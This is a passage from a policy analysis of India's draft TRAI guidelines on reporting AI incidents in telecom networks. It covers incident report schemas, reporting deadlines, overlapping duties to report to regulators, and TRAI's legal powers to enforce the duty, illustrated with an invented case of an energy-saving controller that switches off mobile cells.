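| Those affected | Affected parties, sectors |
| The AI application | Name, version, technology, purpose, deployer, developer, transparency |
| Harm | Physical, environmental, property, psychological, reputational, economic, legal or regulatory, human rights |
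| The submitter (redacted) | Name, email, news sources, extra information |

Neither of the public databases has fields for the application's version, the severity, the causes, or harm to property, mental health or human rights. The version is important in telecoms because a supplier may update the same product at several operators in one week. If TRAI received three reports of incidents involving the same version, it would have good reason to suspect a common fault. The separate fields for deployer and developer would show which incidents involved bought-in AI. "Transparency" covers how clear and accountable the system is to users and whether they can challenge it, which would be useful to know about a spam filter.

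Other fields show that the schema was meant for a shared database, not for a company's report to its regulator. An operator would rarely need to cite a news article about its own outage. "Legal or regulatory harm" includes penalties, so an operator would be telling TRAI what penalties it expected. More seriously, the schema has no separate fields for when the incident ended, when the operator discovered it, how many people it affected or what the operator did to correct it. An operator could put this information in the summary, but TRAI could not then sort or compare it.

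By 2025 the TEC had drafted a way to record and classify AI system failures, unexpected results and the harmful effects of automated decisions, according to *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025), a report in the newspaper Mint. The TEC standard that the government adopted in April 2026 is presumably the finished version. If it keeps most of the fields in Agarwal and Nene's paper, it has the same gaps. Even so, it would be the obvious starting point for TRAI, because it already has official status in Indian telecoms.

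*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, includes a list written specifically for mandatory reporting. It draws on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. According to CSET's summary, the list covers the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context and circumstances. Agarwal and Nene have no field for circumstances, which would be essential in the controller case because the outage is hard to understand without knowing about the upgrade to the base stations. CSET's list is deliberately general, so TRAI would still have to decide which technical data it wanted from a radio network.

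International standards are at an earlier stage. The OECD asked the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two global standards bodies, to turn the OECD's reporting framework of 29 data elements into a standard, ISO/IEC 25870. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft with 36 elements in five categories, the largest of which covers the incident and its harm. The draft specifies only the minimum needed to describe an incident.

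Garris, the project editor, gives October 2027 as the target date for the standard, which has three more draft stages to pass first. The standard will not specify when an organisation must report an incident, who must report it or to whom, so TRAI would still have to decide these points. The standard's definition of an incident includes events that can result in harm, so it covers near misses.

Agarwal is also an editor of the ITU's *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks*, a draft from the UN's telecoms agency. It would give cable companies a machine-readable format for AI incident records that fits their existing performance measures. Work on the draft began in November 2025 with a target of July 2026, and India submitted the DoT's *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC* (2026) for a meeting that month. The draft would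 not apply to mobile networks, but TRAI could also adopt a format that software can fill in and read.

### A sample report

The report below uses fields from Agarwal and Nene's schema and taxonomy, plus four added fields, each marked with an asterisk. All details are invented, and the operator is assumed to have rated the incident high.

| Field | Known on the first day | Known only after investigation |
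| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | Loss of mobile service after an energy-saving controller switched off cells | No change |
| Start and end* | Saturday, 5 pm to 10 pm | Exact times for each cell |
| Discovery* | 8.30 pm, through customer complaints | Three earlier incidents with the same fault |
| Location | One district | Full list of cells |
| Number affected* | 300,000 to 500,000, estimated from the previous Saturday's traffic | 400,000, from records of connected phones |
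| Application and purpose | Controller that saves power by switching off idle cells | No change |
| Version | 3.1, according to the operator's inventory | 3.2, which the supplier had installed five weeks earlier |
| Deployer and developer | The operator; its supplier | No change |
| Incident type | Network disruption | Also AI mismanagement |
| Affected system | Access network (base stations) | No change |
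| Severity | High, provisional | Confirmed or revised |
| Cause | The controller switched off the cells; reason unknown | Upgraded stations sent no traffic counts, and version 3.2 read this as no traffic |
| Physical harm | Unknown | Result of enquiries about failed emergency calls |
| Economic harm | Unknown | Estimate from customers' claims |
| Correction* | Controller disabled, cells switched on | Controller now leaves cells on when data are missing; operator reassessed it before reuse |

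The first-day column has enough information for TRAI to understand what happened and to ask whether other operators use the same controller. But the software version in it is wrong. The operator gave the version in its inventory because it did not know about the supplier's update, and TRAI might have spent days looking for the fault in the wrong software. Letting operators mark each entry on the form as confirmed or provisional would reduce that risk, and they would be less afraid to report early if they could correct an entry without penalty.

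Most of the second column depends on the supplier's logs and on an honest investigation. CSET recommends an independent investigative agency to uncover information that is not apparent when an organisation first reports. Such an agency would help when an operator and its supplier blamed each other, but India would have to create and staff it, and few telecom incidents would justify its attention. A required follow-up report would be cheaper, but TRAI would have to rely on the operator's own account.

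The cause would be hard to classify even after a good investigation. Agarwal and Nene's taxonomy lists four causes: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related AI error. The controller's failure could count as misconfiguration, which includes "faulty automation", or as human-related error, which includes "design flaws". Two operators could file the same fault under different headings, and neither would show that missing data triggered it. TRAI could add a category for missing, outdated or unrepresentative data, which would also cover the beam-steering model that was trained on a single diagonal path.

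## When a report would be due, and which other Indian duties apply

The draft leaves the reporting deadline for TRAI to prescribe, and Free Press Journal reported that TRAI had not yet done so. The deadline could still be a matter of hours or weeks, which matters because a report that arrives a month late is no use as a warning, even if the form is well designed.

Indian operators already have to report cyber attacks and large outages, and a new law will soon require them to give notice of personal data leaks. Each duty has its own deadline. One AI failure could trigger several duties at once, or none.

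### When the clock would start

A six-hour deadline is of little use until TRAI decides when the six hours start. In the energy-saving controller example, the cells went off at five on a Saturday afternoon, and a call-centre supervisor noticed at half past eight that evening. Suppose engineers checked the command logs at nine the next morning and confirmed that the controller had switched off the cells, and the operator rated the incident high at noon on Monday.

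| The clock starts when | Time in this case | A six-hour report is due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The failure occurs | Saturday, 5 pm | Saturday, 11 pm |
| The operator detects it | Saturday, 8.30 pm | Sunday, 2.30 am |
| The operator confirms that AI was the cause | Sunday, 9 am | Sunday, 3 pm |
| The operator rates the incident high | Monday, noon | Monday, 6 pm |

The same nominal deadline produces reports almost two days apart.

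Counting the deadline from the failure is simple and hard to manipulate, but it only works for failures that people notice quickly. The operator whose spam filter blocked 20,000 legitimate numbers for two days would have missed a six-hour deadline before it knew anything was wrong. If a model had slowed a rural district's data for a year before anyone noticed, the report would already be about a year overdue.

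If the clock started only when an incident was confirmed, an operator could delay the deadline by investigating slowly. Starting it at the severity rating would be worse, because an operator could leave the rating blank for weeks without breaking the rules. The draft could be read this way, since an incident is not reportable until somebody has rated it critical or high. TRAI could prevent this delay by requiring a provisional rating within a day of detection and treating any unrated incident as high.

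Detection also needs a definition. Call-centre staff probably took the first complaints soon after five, three hours before their supervisor saw the pattern. A supplier that monitors its product remotely might have seen the fault before either. The fairest starting point is probably when anyone running or monitoring the system for the operator, including a supplier, has good reason to suspect that AI contributed to a serious failure. A cluster of complaints from one district would be reason enough, but a single complaint would not.

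TRAI would also have to decide whether to require one report or two. A single early report would contain mistakes, such as the wrong software version in the sample report on the controller, while a single later report would come too late to serve as a warning. A short first notice followed by a full report would avoid both problems but require more paperwork.

How quickly TRAI needs the first notice depends on how it would use it. The most urgent use would be to warn other operators that run the same product, since TRAI cannot switch an operator's cells back on itself. A few hours could matter for that warning if the supplier was still sending out a faulty update. For most other incidents, a day would be soon enough.

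### What operators must already report

The table lists the main existing duties as of the end of 2025. An operator would need to check for later amendments before relying on it.

| Source of the duty | Trigger | Recipient | First report | Fuller report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telecom Cyber Security Rules 2024 | An event with a real or potential risk to telecom cyber security | The central government, through the DoT | 6 hours after the operator becomes aware | 24 hours after it becomes aware |
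| CERT-In Directions 2022 | Any of 20 listed types of cyber incident | CERT-In | 6 hours after the operator notices or someone tells it | No fixed deadline |
| TRAI's outage instruction of 2023 | All consumers in a district lose service for more than 4 hours | TRAI | 24 hours after the outage starts | 72 hours after service returns |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025 | A breach of personal data | The Data Protection Board and the people affected | Without delay | 72 hours after the operator becomes aware (Board only) |

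Three of the four already use two stages, so a short notice followed by a full report would be familiar to operators.

The Telecom Cyber Security Rules, made under the Telecommunications Act, have applied since November 2024. They require two reports on an incident. The first describes the incident and the affected systems, and the second gives the number of users affected, the duration, the area, the extent of the disruption and the remedy. The AI incident schema that Agarwal and Nene published in 2025 has no separate fields for the number of users, the duration or the remedy, so TRAI could copy these from the DoT's rules. An amendment to the rules in October 2025 mainly concerned the misuse of phone numbers and device identities.

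Agarwal and Nene point out that the Critical Telecommunication Infrastructure Rules 2024 also require operators of designated critical infrastructure to report security incidents within six hours.

CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, is part of the electronics ministry. Its Directions were issued on 28 April 2022 and took effect that June, with a few more months for small firms. They apply to companies of all kinds and list 20 types of incident, the last of which is an attack on, or suspicious activity affecting, systems related to AI and machine learning. Of the four duties, only this one mentions AI. It covers AI as the target of an attack, so a model that fails without outside interference is not on the list.

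The Directions also require companies to keep system logs for 180 days. That would be long enough to investigate the controller, but for the model that had slowed a rural district for a year, logs from the first half of that year might already be gone.

TRAI's own rule is the closest to the draft because it covers lost service whatever the cause. In March 2023 TRAI told operators to report major outages within a day and to explain the root cause and the correction within three days of restoring service. The 2023 instruction does not require operators to mention AI, though an honest account of the root cause might do so. TRAI's 2024 quality-of-service regulations added rebates for customers when an outage lasts more than 24 hours.

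The data-protection duty has the widest trigger because it covers accidental disclosure as well as theft. The operator must tell the Data Protection Board what happened, when and where it happened, and its likely impact, and later add the causes, the remedies and any findings about who was responsible. It must also tell each affected person the likely consequences and how to protect themselves. But the government gave companies 18 months to prepare when it published the rules in November 2025, so this duty begins in May 2027 unless the government has changed that timetable. An operator that leaked records in December 2026 would have to tell CERT-In but not yet the Board.

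### The controller under attack, hour by hour

Now suppose an attack made the controller fail on a Saturday in June 2027, when all four duties should apply. An attacker breaks into the server that collects traffic counts from the base stations and sets the counts to zero. The controller then treats the cells as idle and switches them off. All 400,000 of the operator's customers in the district lose service for five hours. The attacker also copies the server's records of which cells 60,000 subscribers' phones used.

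| Time | What happens | What the operator must report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturday, 5 pm | The controller switches off the cells | Nothing yet |
| 8.30 pm | The supervisor notices the complaints | Nothing for certain, because the cause is unknown |
| 9 pm | The outage passes four hours | The outage becomes reportable to TRAI |
| 10 pm | Service returns | |
| Sunday, 2.30 am | | First reports to the DoT and CERT-In, if the operator should have suspected an attack at 8.30 pm |
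| 9 am | Engineers find that someone altered the traffic counts | |
| 2 pm | Engineers find that the attacker copied subscriber records | Notice to the Data Protection Board and to 60,000 people, without delay |
| 3 pm | | First reports to the DoT and CERT-In, at the latest |
| 5 pm | | Outage report to TRAI |
| Monday, 9 am | | Fuller report to the DoT |
| Tuesday, 10 pm | | Root cause and correction to TRAI |
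| Wednesday, 2 pm | | Fuller report to the Data Protection Board |
| Not yet set | | AI incident report to TRAI under the draft, if the operator rates the incident critical or high |

Besides the AI report, the operator would make seven filings to four bodies in less than four days and write to 60,000 customers. Four of the seven filings would be due between 2 and 5 p.m. on Sunday, while the same engineers are trying to work out whether the attacker is still inside the network. If the server counted as critical infrastructure, the operator would also have to comply with the rules for such infrastructure.

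The hardest judgement is whether the time limit for reporting starts at 8.30 on Saturday night, when the operator knows that hundreds of thousands of people have no service but does not know why. CERT-In's older 2013 rules, which Agarwal and Nene quote, define a cyber incident as a "real or suspected adverse event", and the DoT's rules include potential risks. On a strict reading, an unexplained mass shutdown is a potential security risk, so the reports are due at 2.30 am. They are due at 3 pm on a more relaxed reading, in which the operator becomes aware of a security incident only when it finds the altered counts. A cautious operator would file during the night and correct the report later.

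From these filings, the DoT would learn how many people lost service, CERT-In how the attacker got in, TRAI how long the outage lasted, and the Board whose records had leaked. But the operator would not specifically have to explain in any of them why the controller treated every busy cell in a district as having gone silent at the same moment, or why nothing stopped it from acting on that error. The operator could close the attacker's route into the server and still have a controller that would do the same thing the next time its data failed. An AI incident report should require this explanation, and it would be worth having even after seven other filings.

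### The same outage without the attack

In the original version of the case, an upgrade, not an attacker, stopped the base stations from sending traffic counts, and the controller treated the missing counts as zero.

The data-protection duty no longer applies because nobody's records leaked. The DoT and CERT-In duties also stop applying once the engineers have found the cause, although the operator might already have filed precautionary reports during the night. TRAI's outage rule still applies because all the operator's customers in the district were without service for more than four hours. The operator must report the outage by 5 p.m. on Sunday and explain the cause by 10 p.m. on Tuesday.

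An accidental AI failure can therefore reach a regulator under the existing rules, but small changes to the facts could keep this one from doing so.

| Incident, with no attack and no leak | Report due under the existing duties |
| --- | --- |
| All 400,000 customers in the district lose service for 5 hours | Outage report to TRAI |
| All 400,000 lose service for 3 hours 50 minutes | None |
| 300,000 of the 400,000 lose service for 5 hours | Probably none |
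| A spam filter blocks 20,000 legitimate numbers for 2 days | None |
| A model slows a rural district's data for a year | None |

The third row is marked "probably" because the outage rule refers to all consumers in a district. If a quarter of them kept their signal, the operator could say the condition was not met. That would be odd, because 300,000 people without service in a crowded district might outnumber the whole population of a remote one.

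CERT-In's rules could be read to cover accidents too, because the 2013 definition includes harm to critical services through loss of availability. Agarwal and Nene accept that this is broad enough to cover a complete network outage caused by AI. But they object that the incidents companies must report are all described in terms of security, such as unauthorised access and the compromise of critical systems. The AI entry in the 2022 Directions is worded in the same way. An operator that reported an ordinary software accident to CERT-In would be doing more than the list clearly requires.

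In the draft, TRAI is concerned about more than security. According to Kumar, TRAI warned that AI systems that function incorrectly could disrupt services, affect consumers and threaten critical infrastructure. All five rows in the table fit that description. The draft could therefore bring the incidents in the lower four rows to TRAI's attention, but only if the severity criteria cover more than the size of an outage. If TRAI defined "high" as the loss of a whole district for several hours, the AI report would mostly duplicate the outage report.

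### How Agarwal and Nene identified the gap

Agarwal and Nene are the main source for the idea that Indian reporting law does not cover accidental AI failures. Their 2026 article is a qualitative case study of India, which they chose partly because, like most countries, it has no general AI law. They define a telecom AI incident and check the definition against three bodies of law: the Information Technology Act with CERT-In's 2013 rules, the Telecommunications Act with its 2024 rules, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. They then review what stops companies from reporting and what the public incident databases leave out, and make eight proposals.

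To show what the law misses, they list 22 kinds of incident. Five are cyber-security incidents, such as an attacker feeding misleading inputs to an intrusion detector. Five concern personal data, such as a chatbot that discloses private information. The other twelve are neither, and they include:

- a traffic manager that gives priority to low-value traffic
- a model that misreads seasonal demand and leaves a busy area short of capacity
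- a system that restores service in the wrong order after an outage, so that the customers who most need it wait longest
- a model trained on too little data that keeps adding capacity nobody needs

These twelve are plausible examples, not a count of real events, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that data on AI failures in Indian telecoms are scarce, which they attribute to the lack of mandatory reporting.

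The boundaries between the groups are also less clear than the list suggests. An AI firewall that blocks legitimate traffic appears among the cyber-security incidents, while the article treats an anti-spam system that blocks legitimate messages as a matter of fairness and service quality. The two failures affect the customer in much the same way, so an operator would need a better test to decide whether it must file within six hours.

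The legal review identifies four gaps. Telecom law concentrates on cyber security. The broader laws apply only when there is a security violation or a breach of personal data. None of the laws was written with autonomous systems in mind. Existing reporting is meant to deal with the immediate threat, with little effort to learn from failures over time.

The wording of the cited rules supports the first two gaps well, but the review leaves out two important instruments. Including CERT-In's 2022 Directions, which have an entry on AI systems, would strengthen the coverage of attacks without changing the conclusion about accidents. Omitting TRAI's outage rule is more serious, because that rule covers some accidental AI failures and the reports go to the same regulator that now wants AI reports. The gap is therefore narrower than the article suggests, though it still includes most of the twelve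 examples. It consists of accidental failures that fall short of a district-wide outage, and the AI-specific facts about failures that do cause one.

Much of their proposal resembles the draft, although there is no direct evidence that TRAI used their work. The draft goes further in one respect, because its duties to record and investigate also cover minor incidents.

| Agarwal and Nene's proposal | What press accounts of the draft describe |
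| --- | --- |
| Require AI incident reports in rules under the Telecommunications Act | A reporting duty, but in guidelines issued by TRAI |
| Give an existing body, such as the TEC or TRAI, responsibility for AI incidents | Serious incidents go to TRAI |
| Require risk assessments and graded risk levels | Three risk classes, with assessments before use |
| Offer incentives for reporting | None mentioned |
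| Protect personal data, business secrets and the identity of those who report | Secure and lawful data handling in general, with nothing specific to incident reports |
| Standardise the format and the categories | TRAI would prescribe a format |
| Add AI tests to telecom equipment certification | None mentioned, though operators would assess their own systems |
| Cooperate with other countries on incident reporting | None mentioned |

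Agarwal and Nene propose testing AI incident reporting in a regulatory sandbox before a full launch, which would help TRAI set the missing deadline. The Telecommunications Act provides for these sandboxes, in which companies can try new arrangements under supervision. TRAI could ask a large operator, a small one and a tower company to file practice reports for six months. It would then know how long each took to detect a failure, link it to an AI system and fill in the form. Agarwal and Nene also suggest phased schedules for operators with fewer resources, which the trial would make easier to design.

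### One filing or several

An operator under attack could already have seven other reports to file that week, so there is an obvious case for combining the AI report with one of them.

The engineers who understand the failure also have to repair it, and each form takes them away from that work. Many of the facts are the same on every form, such as when the incident began and ended, where it happened and how many people it affected. An operator that enters them four times will eventually enter them inconsistently. If the DoT receives a figure of 400,000 subscribers and TRAI receives an early estimate of 300,000, someone will have to explain the difference. Separate reports also make it easy to count one incident twice.

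One argument against a combined form is that cyber reports and AI reports have different purposes. Agarwal and Nene argue that cyber reports mainly help to prevent attacks, while AI reports should gather structured data to improve models and stop failures from recurring. A combined form would also have to meet the earliest deadline, which is six hours. At that point, the operator in the controller case did not yet know that anyone had altered the data. Operators would enter "unknown" in most of the AI fields and would be under little pressure to update them after the emergency.

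Staff may also be more candid in a separate AI incident report. According to Digital Watch, the TEC's proposed AI incident guidelines put learning from incidents ahead of penalising those who report them, and favour self-regulation to avoid an excessive compliance burden. Staff are more likely to admit that a controller had no check for missing data if they are writing for engineers who want to prevent a repeat, whereas lawyers will probably review every sentence of a filing about a live attack. However, TRAI also regulates the operator, which weakens this argument, because a separate form addressed to TRAI could make the lawyers just as nervous.

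The strongest reason for a separate duty is that many AI incidents, such as the spam filter's mistake and the slow rural data, don't currently have to be reported to any authority. The Pioneer reported that TRAI's chairman, Lahoti, said in September that consumers' trust depends on fair treatment and effective redress, among other things. TRAI would learn least about either from existing reports when failures like these two occur.

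TRAI could not impose a combined filing by itself, because it has no power to change what the DoT, CERT-In or the Data Protection Board require. At least two ministries would have to agree. A combined filing would also send details of security weaknesses to offices that do not need them. A more modest arrangement would be a common first page that the operator could attach to every filing, giving the time, place, systems and number of people affected. All the recipients would use the same incident number, but each would add its own questions and keep its own deadline.

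TRAI could merge the two reports it receives on its own authority. In the outage report, it could ask whether an AI system had sent commands to the affected equipment shortly before the failure, or should have warned of it. If so, the operator would fill in the AI section when it explained the root cause, three days after restoring service. In the controller case, the operator would file one first notice on Sunday and one full report on Tuesday, with later corrections if the supplier's logs arrived late. Operators would also end up reporting incidents that none of their staff had thought of as AI failures.

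Other AI incidents would need a separate report. TRAI could set the same 24-hour limit for a first notice, counted from detection. The full report would need a fixed period, perhaps a month, because a slow harm has no moment when service returns.

A merged form would also fail when one company has to report the outage and another runs the AI. If a tower company's AI cut the power at its sites and Jio's customers lost service across a district, Jio would have to report the outage but might know only that the power had failed. The tower company would have the AI logs but no outage to report. TRAI would need a report from each company and a shared incident number to connect them.

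## Whether TRAI could enforce the duty, and what operators have argued

An operator that ignored TRAI's forms and deadlines would face consequences only if the reporting duty had legal force. It is unclear whether even the final guidelines would be binding, though Free Press Journal calls incident reporting "mandatory" in its headline.

The press accounts do not identify any section of the TRAI Act as the draft's legal basis. The official statement, as reported by Prokerala, says the purpose is more "clarity, predictability and accountability" and mentions no statutory power. If the draft itself cites a statutory power, that would settle much of the discussion below.

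### TRAI's four instruments

*The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997* (India Code, 1997), TRAI's founding statute, gives it four main ways to act on the industry, and guidelines are not one of them.

| Instrument | What TRAI can do | If the recipient ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation (section 11) | Advise the central government on licences, technology and the industry in general | Nothing, because the government is free to disagree |
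| Request for information (section 12) | Order a service provider to supply information about its affairs, start an inquiry or inspect documents | The Act sets no separate fine, so TRAI might have to follow up with a direction |
| Direction (sections 12 and 13) | Tell service providers what to do on a limited list of subjects | A court can impose a fine |
| Regulation (section 36) | Make general rules to carry out the purposes of the Act | TRAI can direct the operator to comply, and a court can fine it for disobeying |

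The legal status of the final text depends on the power TRAI uses to issue it. If TRAI issued it under section 13, it would be a direction, even if it were still titled "guidelines". If TRAI relied on no power, the text would be advice, and an operator could decline to follow it without breaking the law.

TRAI can issue directions only on certain subjects, which include compliance with licence terms, interconnection and quality of service, but not AI. It can make recommendations about technological improvements, but not issue directions on them. TRAI would therefore have to tie each AI incident to a permitted subject, most naturally quality of service. That is easy for the energy-saving controller that cut off 400,000 subscribers, and fairly easy for the spam filter that blocked legitimate callers. It is harder for a near miss, in which nobody's service suffered, or for a tower company that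 has no subscribers.

TRAI's power to request information might be a simpler basis for the reporting duty. TRAI can make a request "at any time", and the Act does not limit requests to listed subjects. An incident report is plainly information about an operator's affairs. That power would not support the rest of the draft, such as the internal committee or the approval of systems before use, but TRAI could separate the reporting duty from those.

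Section 12 may also let TRAI obtain documents from suppliers. Once TRAI has opened an inquiry into an operator, the duty to produce relevant documents extends to anyone who has had business dealings with the operator's directors or managers. That seems wide enough to include the company that built the energy controller, so TRAI might obtain decision logs that the operator itself had no contractual right to see. The penalty is the weak point, because the Act punishes people who violate TRAI's "directions", and a supplier or operator could argue that an order for information is not a direction.

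Regulations would be the most secure basis for enforcing the duty. TRAI can make them without the government's consent, but it must lay them before Parliament for 30 days, and the two Houses can agree to change or annul them.

### From a missing report to a fine

The Supreme Court explained how these powers relate to each other on 24 July 2026, in a judgment reproduced in Supreme Court Observer's *TRAI's Power to Enforce Telecom Regulations* (2026). In 2008, four local cable operators in Tamil Nadu complained that a larger company, Polimer Cable Network, had cut off their television signals. TRAI's regulations required three weeks' notice before a disconnection. TRAI directed Polimer to restore the signals, and police later reported that it had not. TRAI then asked the company to explain why it should not be prosecuted.

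Polimer went to the telecom tribunal, which ruled in 2010 that TRAI had no power to decide a dispute between two companies. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that TRAI had not decided the dispute but had only told a company to obey an existing rule. A direction is valid if it secures compliance with a regulation, a licence condition or anything else on the permitted list. But TRAI cannot find the company guilty or collect the fine. It can only complain to a magistrate's court, which decides guilt and the fine.

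The Court also repeated an earlier ruling that TRAI's power to make regulations is "wide and pervasive" and extends beyond the subjects on which it can issue directions. That suggests TRAI could first make a regulation requiring reports of AI incidents, then direct any operator that failed to send one. The direction would no longer depend on whether a particular failure affected quality of service, because it would enforce the regulation.

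A court can fine an operator up to ₹100,000 for a first offence and ₹200,000 for a later one, plus up to ₹200,000 for each day the breach continues. An operator that went 30 days without obeying a direction to file a report would risk at most ₹6.1 million, a trivial sum for Jio or Airtel. Nearly all of that would come from the daily fine, which only helps if TRAI knows that a report is missing.

Managers might worry more about their personal liability. When a company commits an offence under the TRAI Act, the people in charge of its business are also guilty unless they prove that they did not know about it or that they took all due care. A director or manager whose neglect led to the offence is also liable. The senior executive who chaired an operator's AI Governance and Safety Committee would be an obvious person for TRAI to name in a complaint, although the punishment would still be a fine.

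Enforcement can also be very slow. Polimer cut the signals in June 2008, and 18 years later the Supreme Court was still deciding whether TRAI could begin a prosecution. Few cases will take that long, particularly now that the Court has answered the question. Even so, a regulator cannot rely on this procedure to learn about a faulty software update within a day.

### The limits that the call-drop case set

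The operators' association, COAI, has successfully challenged a TRAI regulation in court before. In 2015 TRAI ordered mobile operators to credit callers ₹1 for each dropped call, up to three a day, starting in January 2016. COAI and several operators challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court struck it down in May 2016.

The Court held that the regulation exceeded TRAI's powers and was arbitrary. It objected that operators would have to pay whether or not they had caused the dropped call. TRAI's own quality standard allowed up to 2% of calls to drop, so a company could meet the standard and still owe compensation. The Court also found that TRAI had not dealt properly with the industry's objections, although the Act requires it to work transparently.

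The judgment and the 2026 ruling are compatible. TRAI can regulate a wide range of subjects, but it has to do so reasonably and explain its decisions.

A duty to report AI incidents should be easier to defend than the call-drop rule, because a company can report a failure without being at fault for it. An automatic fine for every serious AI incident would be much closer to what the Court rejected. If a supplier changed the energy controller remotely without telling the operator, and this caused an outage, TRAI could reasonably require the operator to report it. But punishing the operator without considering what it could have done would raise the same objection.

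The vague line between "moderate" and "high" severity is only inconvenient while the guidelines are advisory, but it would also become a legal problem if courts could fine operators for failing to report high-severity incidents. An operator would have a good argument that the guidelines didn't define "high". TRAI therefore needs to define the levels before it attaches penalties to them, and should record why it accepted or rejected the industry's comments.

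### What the Telecommunications Act 2023 changes

The 2023 Act has done little to change TRAI's powers. As of 17 November 2025, India Code showed only one of its amendments to the TRAI Act as in force, and that amendment concerned who may serve as chairperson or member. TRAI's powers to request information and issue directions still apply to "service providers", a term that covers the government when it acts as a service provider and companies licensed under the Telegraph Act of 1885.

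This matters because the draft also covers companies with authorisations under the new Act. A company that had never held an old licence could claim that it was not a service provider and that TRAI could not direct it. A mobile operator would probably lose this argument, because Indian law generally treats a reference to a repealed provision as a reference to its replacement. A tower company would have a better case, since the definition of a licensee refers to providing public telecom services. Parliament could remove the doubt by updating the definitions.

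The larger change is to the government's powers. Under the 2023 Act, an adjudicating officer can impose civil penalties of up to ₹50 million for the most severe breaches of an authorisation's terms. If the DoT made AI incident reporting one of those terms, an operator that concealed a serious failure would risk a penalty of up to 500 times TRAI's maximum fine for a first offence. TRAI could also issue directions about reporting, because compliance with licence terms is one of the matters on which it may issue them.

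If an operator stays on its old licence, the government can use that licence's penalty clauses. In December 2004 the DoT imposed a penalty of ₹1.5 billion on Reliance Infocomm for breaching several licence conditions. The company challenged the penalty before the Telecom Disputes Settlement Tribunal in *Reliance Infocomm Limited vs Union Of India* (2005). Whatever the merits of that penalty, its size shows that a licensor can demand much more than TRAI can ask a magistrate to impose.

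TRAI wants the reports but has weak penalties, and the department, which has strong ones, has not proposed this duty. Agarwal and Nene suggest putting AI incident reporting into rules under the 2023 Act. That would fix the mismatch, but the government would have to agree, and it has been slow to act on TRAI's advice about AI before.

### Two binding measures from the same year

TRAI knows how to write binding rules about AI, and did so twice in 2026.

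| | February direction on spam data | November complaint regulations | October draft on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Direction | Regulations | Guidelines |
| Status | Operators had 30 days to comply | Issued on 2 November | Open for comment until 27 November |
| Example of a requirement | Share a flagged number within two hours | Provide human support for 16 hours a day | Report serious incidents, by a deadline to be set |
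| Financial consequence | Court fines for disobeying a direction | Penalties of up to ₹2 million | None mentioned in press accounts |

Under the February direction, an operator whose AI system flags an incoming call's number as suspected spam has two hours to tell the caller's operator, according to Indian Infrastructure. The caller's operator must inform the customer and check the customer's identity documents. If the systems flag five or more numbers linked to the same sender within ten days, the operator must take action. These steps are specific enough for an official to check against a log, but nobody could check in the same way whether an operator had reported every "high" incident in time, because TRAI has defined neither "high" nor the deadline.

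The direction also has a firmer legal basis, since TRAI already had regulations on commercial calls and messages. PSU Watch reported that TRAI proposed amending those regulations when it wanted to go further and cut off people whose numbers the filters had flagged. TRAI seems to consider regulations the proper way to impose serious consequences.

TRAI took about six months to finalise its 2026 amendment to the complaint regulations. It released the draft by early May, partly because customers now complain through apps and chatbots that hardly existed when it wrote the original rules in 2012, according to Indian Infrastructure's *TRAI releases draft Telecom Consumers Complaint Redressal (fourth amendment) regulation, 2026* (2026). It issued the final version on 2 November. If TRAI started on a regulation for AI incidents early in 2027, it could plausibly finish within that year.

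TRAI released the AI draft three days before these regulations. The regulations require operators to run AI-enabled complaint centres around the clock and allow penalties of up to ₹2 million for mishandled cases, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI mandates AI-led complaint centres, 16-hour human support* (2026). Operators must therefore use AI to handle complaints, although the duty to report serious failures of that AI is still only a draft.

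For some customers, the complaint rules could matter more than the reporting duty. An operator could face a penalty for mishandling a delivery driver's complaint that a spam filter had blocked his number. But it might face none if it fixed his line promptly and never told TRAI that the filter had blocked 20,000 other people. The rules therefore give operators good reason to treat individual customers properly, but much less reason to disclose a fault that affects many of them.

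After the Polimer judgment, it is somewhat unclear how TRAI would collect such penalties. The Supreme Court said only a court can impose the fines in the TRAI Act. It did not rule on penalties that TRAI writes into its own regulations, and an operator might argue that the same principle applies to them. TRAI could answer that the Court confirmed its wide power to make regulations. It would be wise to settle this before copying the ₹2 million figure into a rule about AI.

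### Punishing silence and protecting disclosure

Larger penalties would not necessarily produce better reports. In the controller case, the three earlier incidents that staff had rated low would be the most informative part of the report for TRAI. They would also be the most useful part to a lawyer for the affected customers, because they show that the company had three warnings.

A report could reach that lawyer by several routes. The telecom tribunal hears disputes between an operator and a group of consumers, and the TRAI Act lets it order the production of documents. Individual customers can go to consumer commissions. The DoT might use an admission to show that the operator had breached its licence. People can also ask public bodies for records under India's Right to Information Act, which has exemptions for commercial secrets.

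The TRAI Act's protection for acts done in good faith covers the government, TRAI and their officials, but not the companies that report to them. Press accounts of the draft do not mention leniency or special confidentiality for incident reports.

TRAI could offer limited leniency without waiting for Parliament. A court can try an offence under the TRAI Act only if TRAI files a complaint, so TRAI could announce that it will not file one over facts that an operator disclosed promptly and completely. The promise should not cover an operator that hid the incident, falsified the report or failed to correct the same fault a second time. TRAI could still order repairs, and customers would keep any claim to compensation.

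But TRAI cannot make that promise for anyone else. The DoT could still penalise the operator, and a tribunal could still demand the report. Keeping incident reports out of other proceedings would probably require legislation. A serious objection is that a customer who could not call an ambulance during the outage might lose a claim because the only good evidence was in a protected file. One compromise would be to protect the report but not the logs and records behind it. Claimants could then prove their case from the original evidence, though they would have to know what to ask for.

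Confidentiality is easier to arrange. TRAI could withhold engineers' names, a supplier's trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, while publishing the basic facts of the incident. Complete secrecy would fit badly with TRAI's legal duty to act transparently and would make it harder to warn other operators that use the same product.

Operators still need to face some penalty for failing to report, because otherwise they would do better commercially by concealing an incident than by reporting it and getting bad publicity. The penalty for deliberate concealment should therefore be much heavier than any consequence of reporting, and ₹100,000 is not enough for a large company. A fair rule would distinguish concealment from an honest mistake about severity, at least until TRAI has published criteria.

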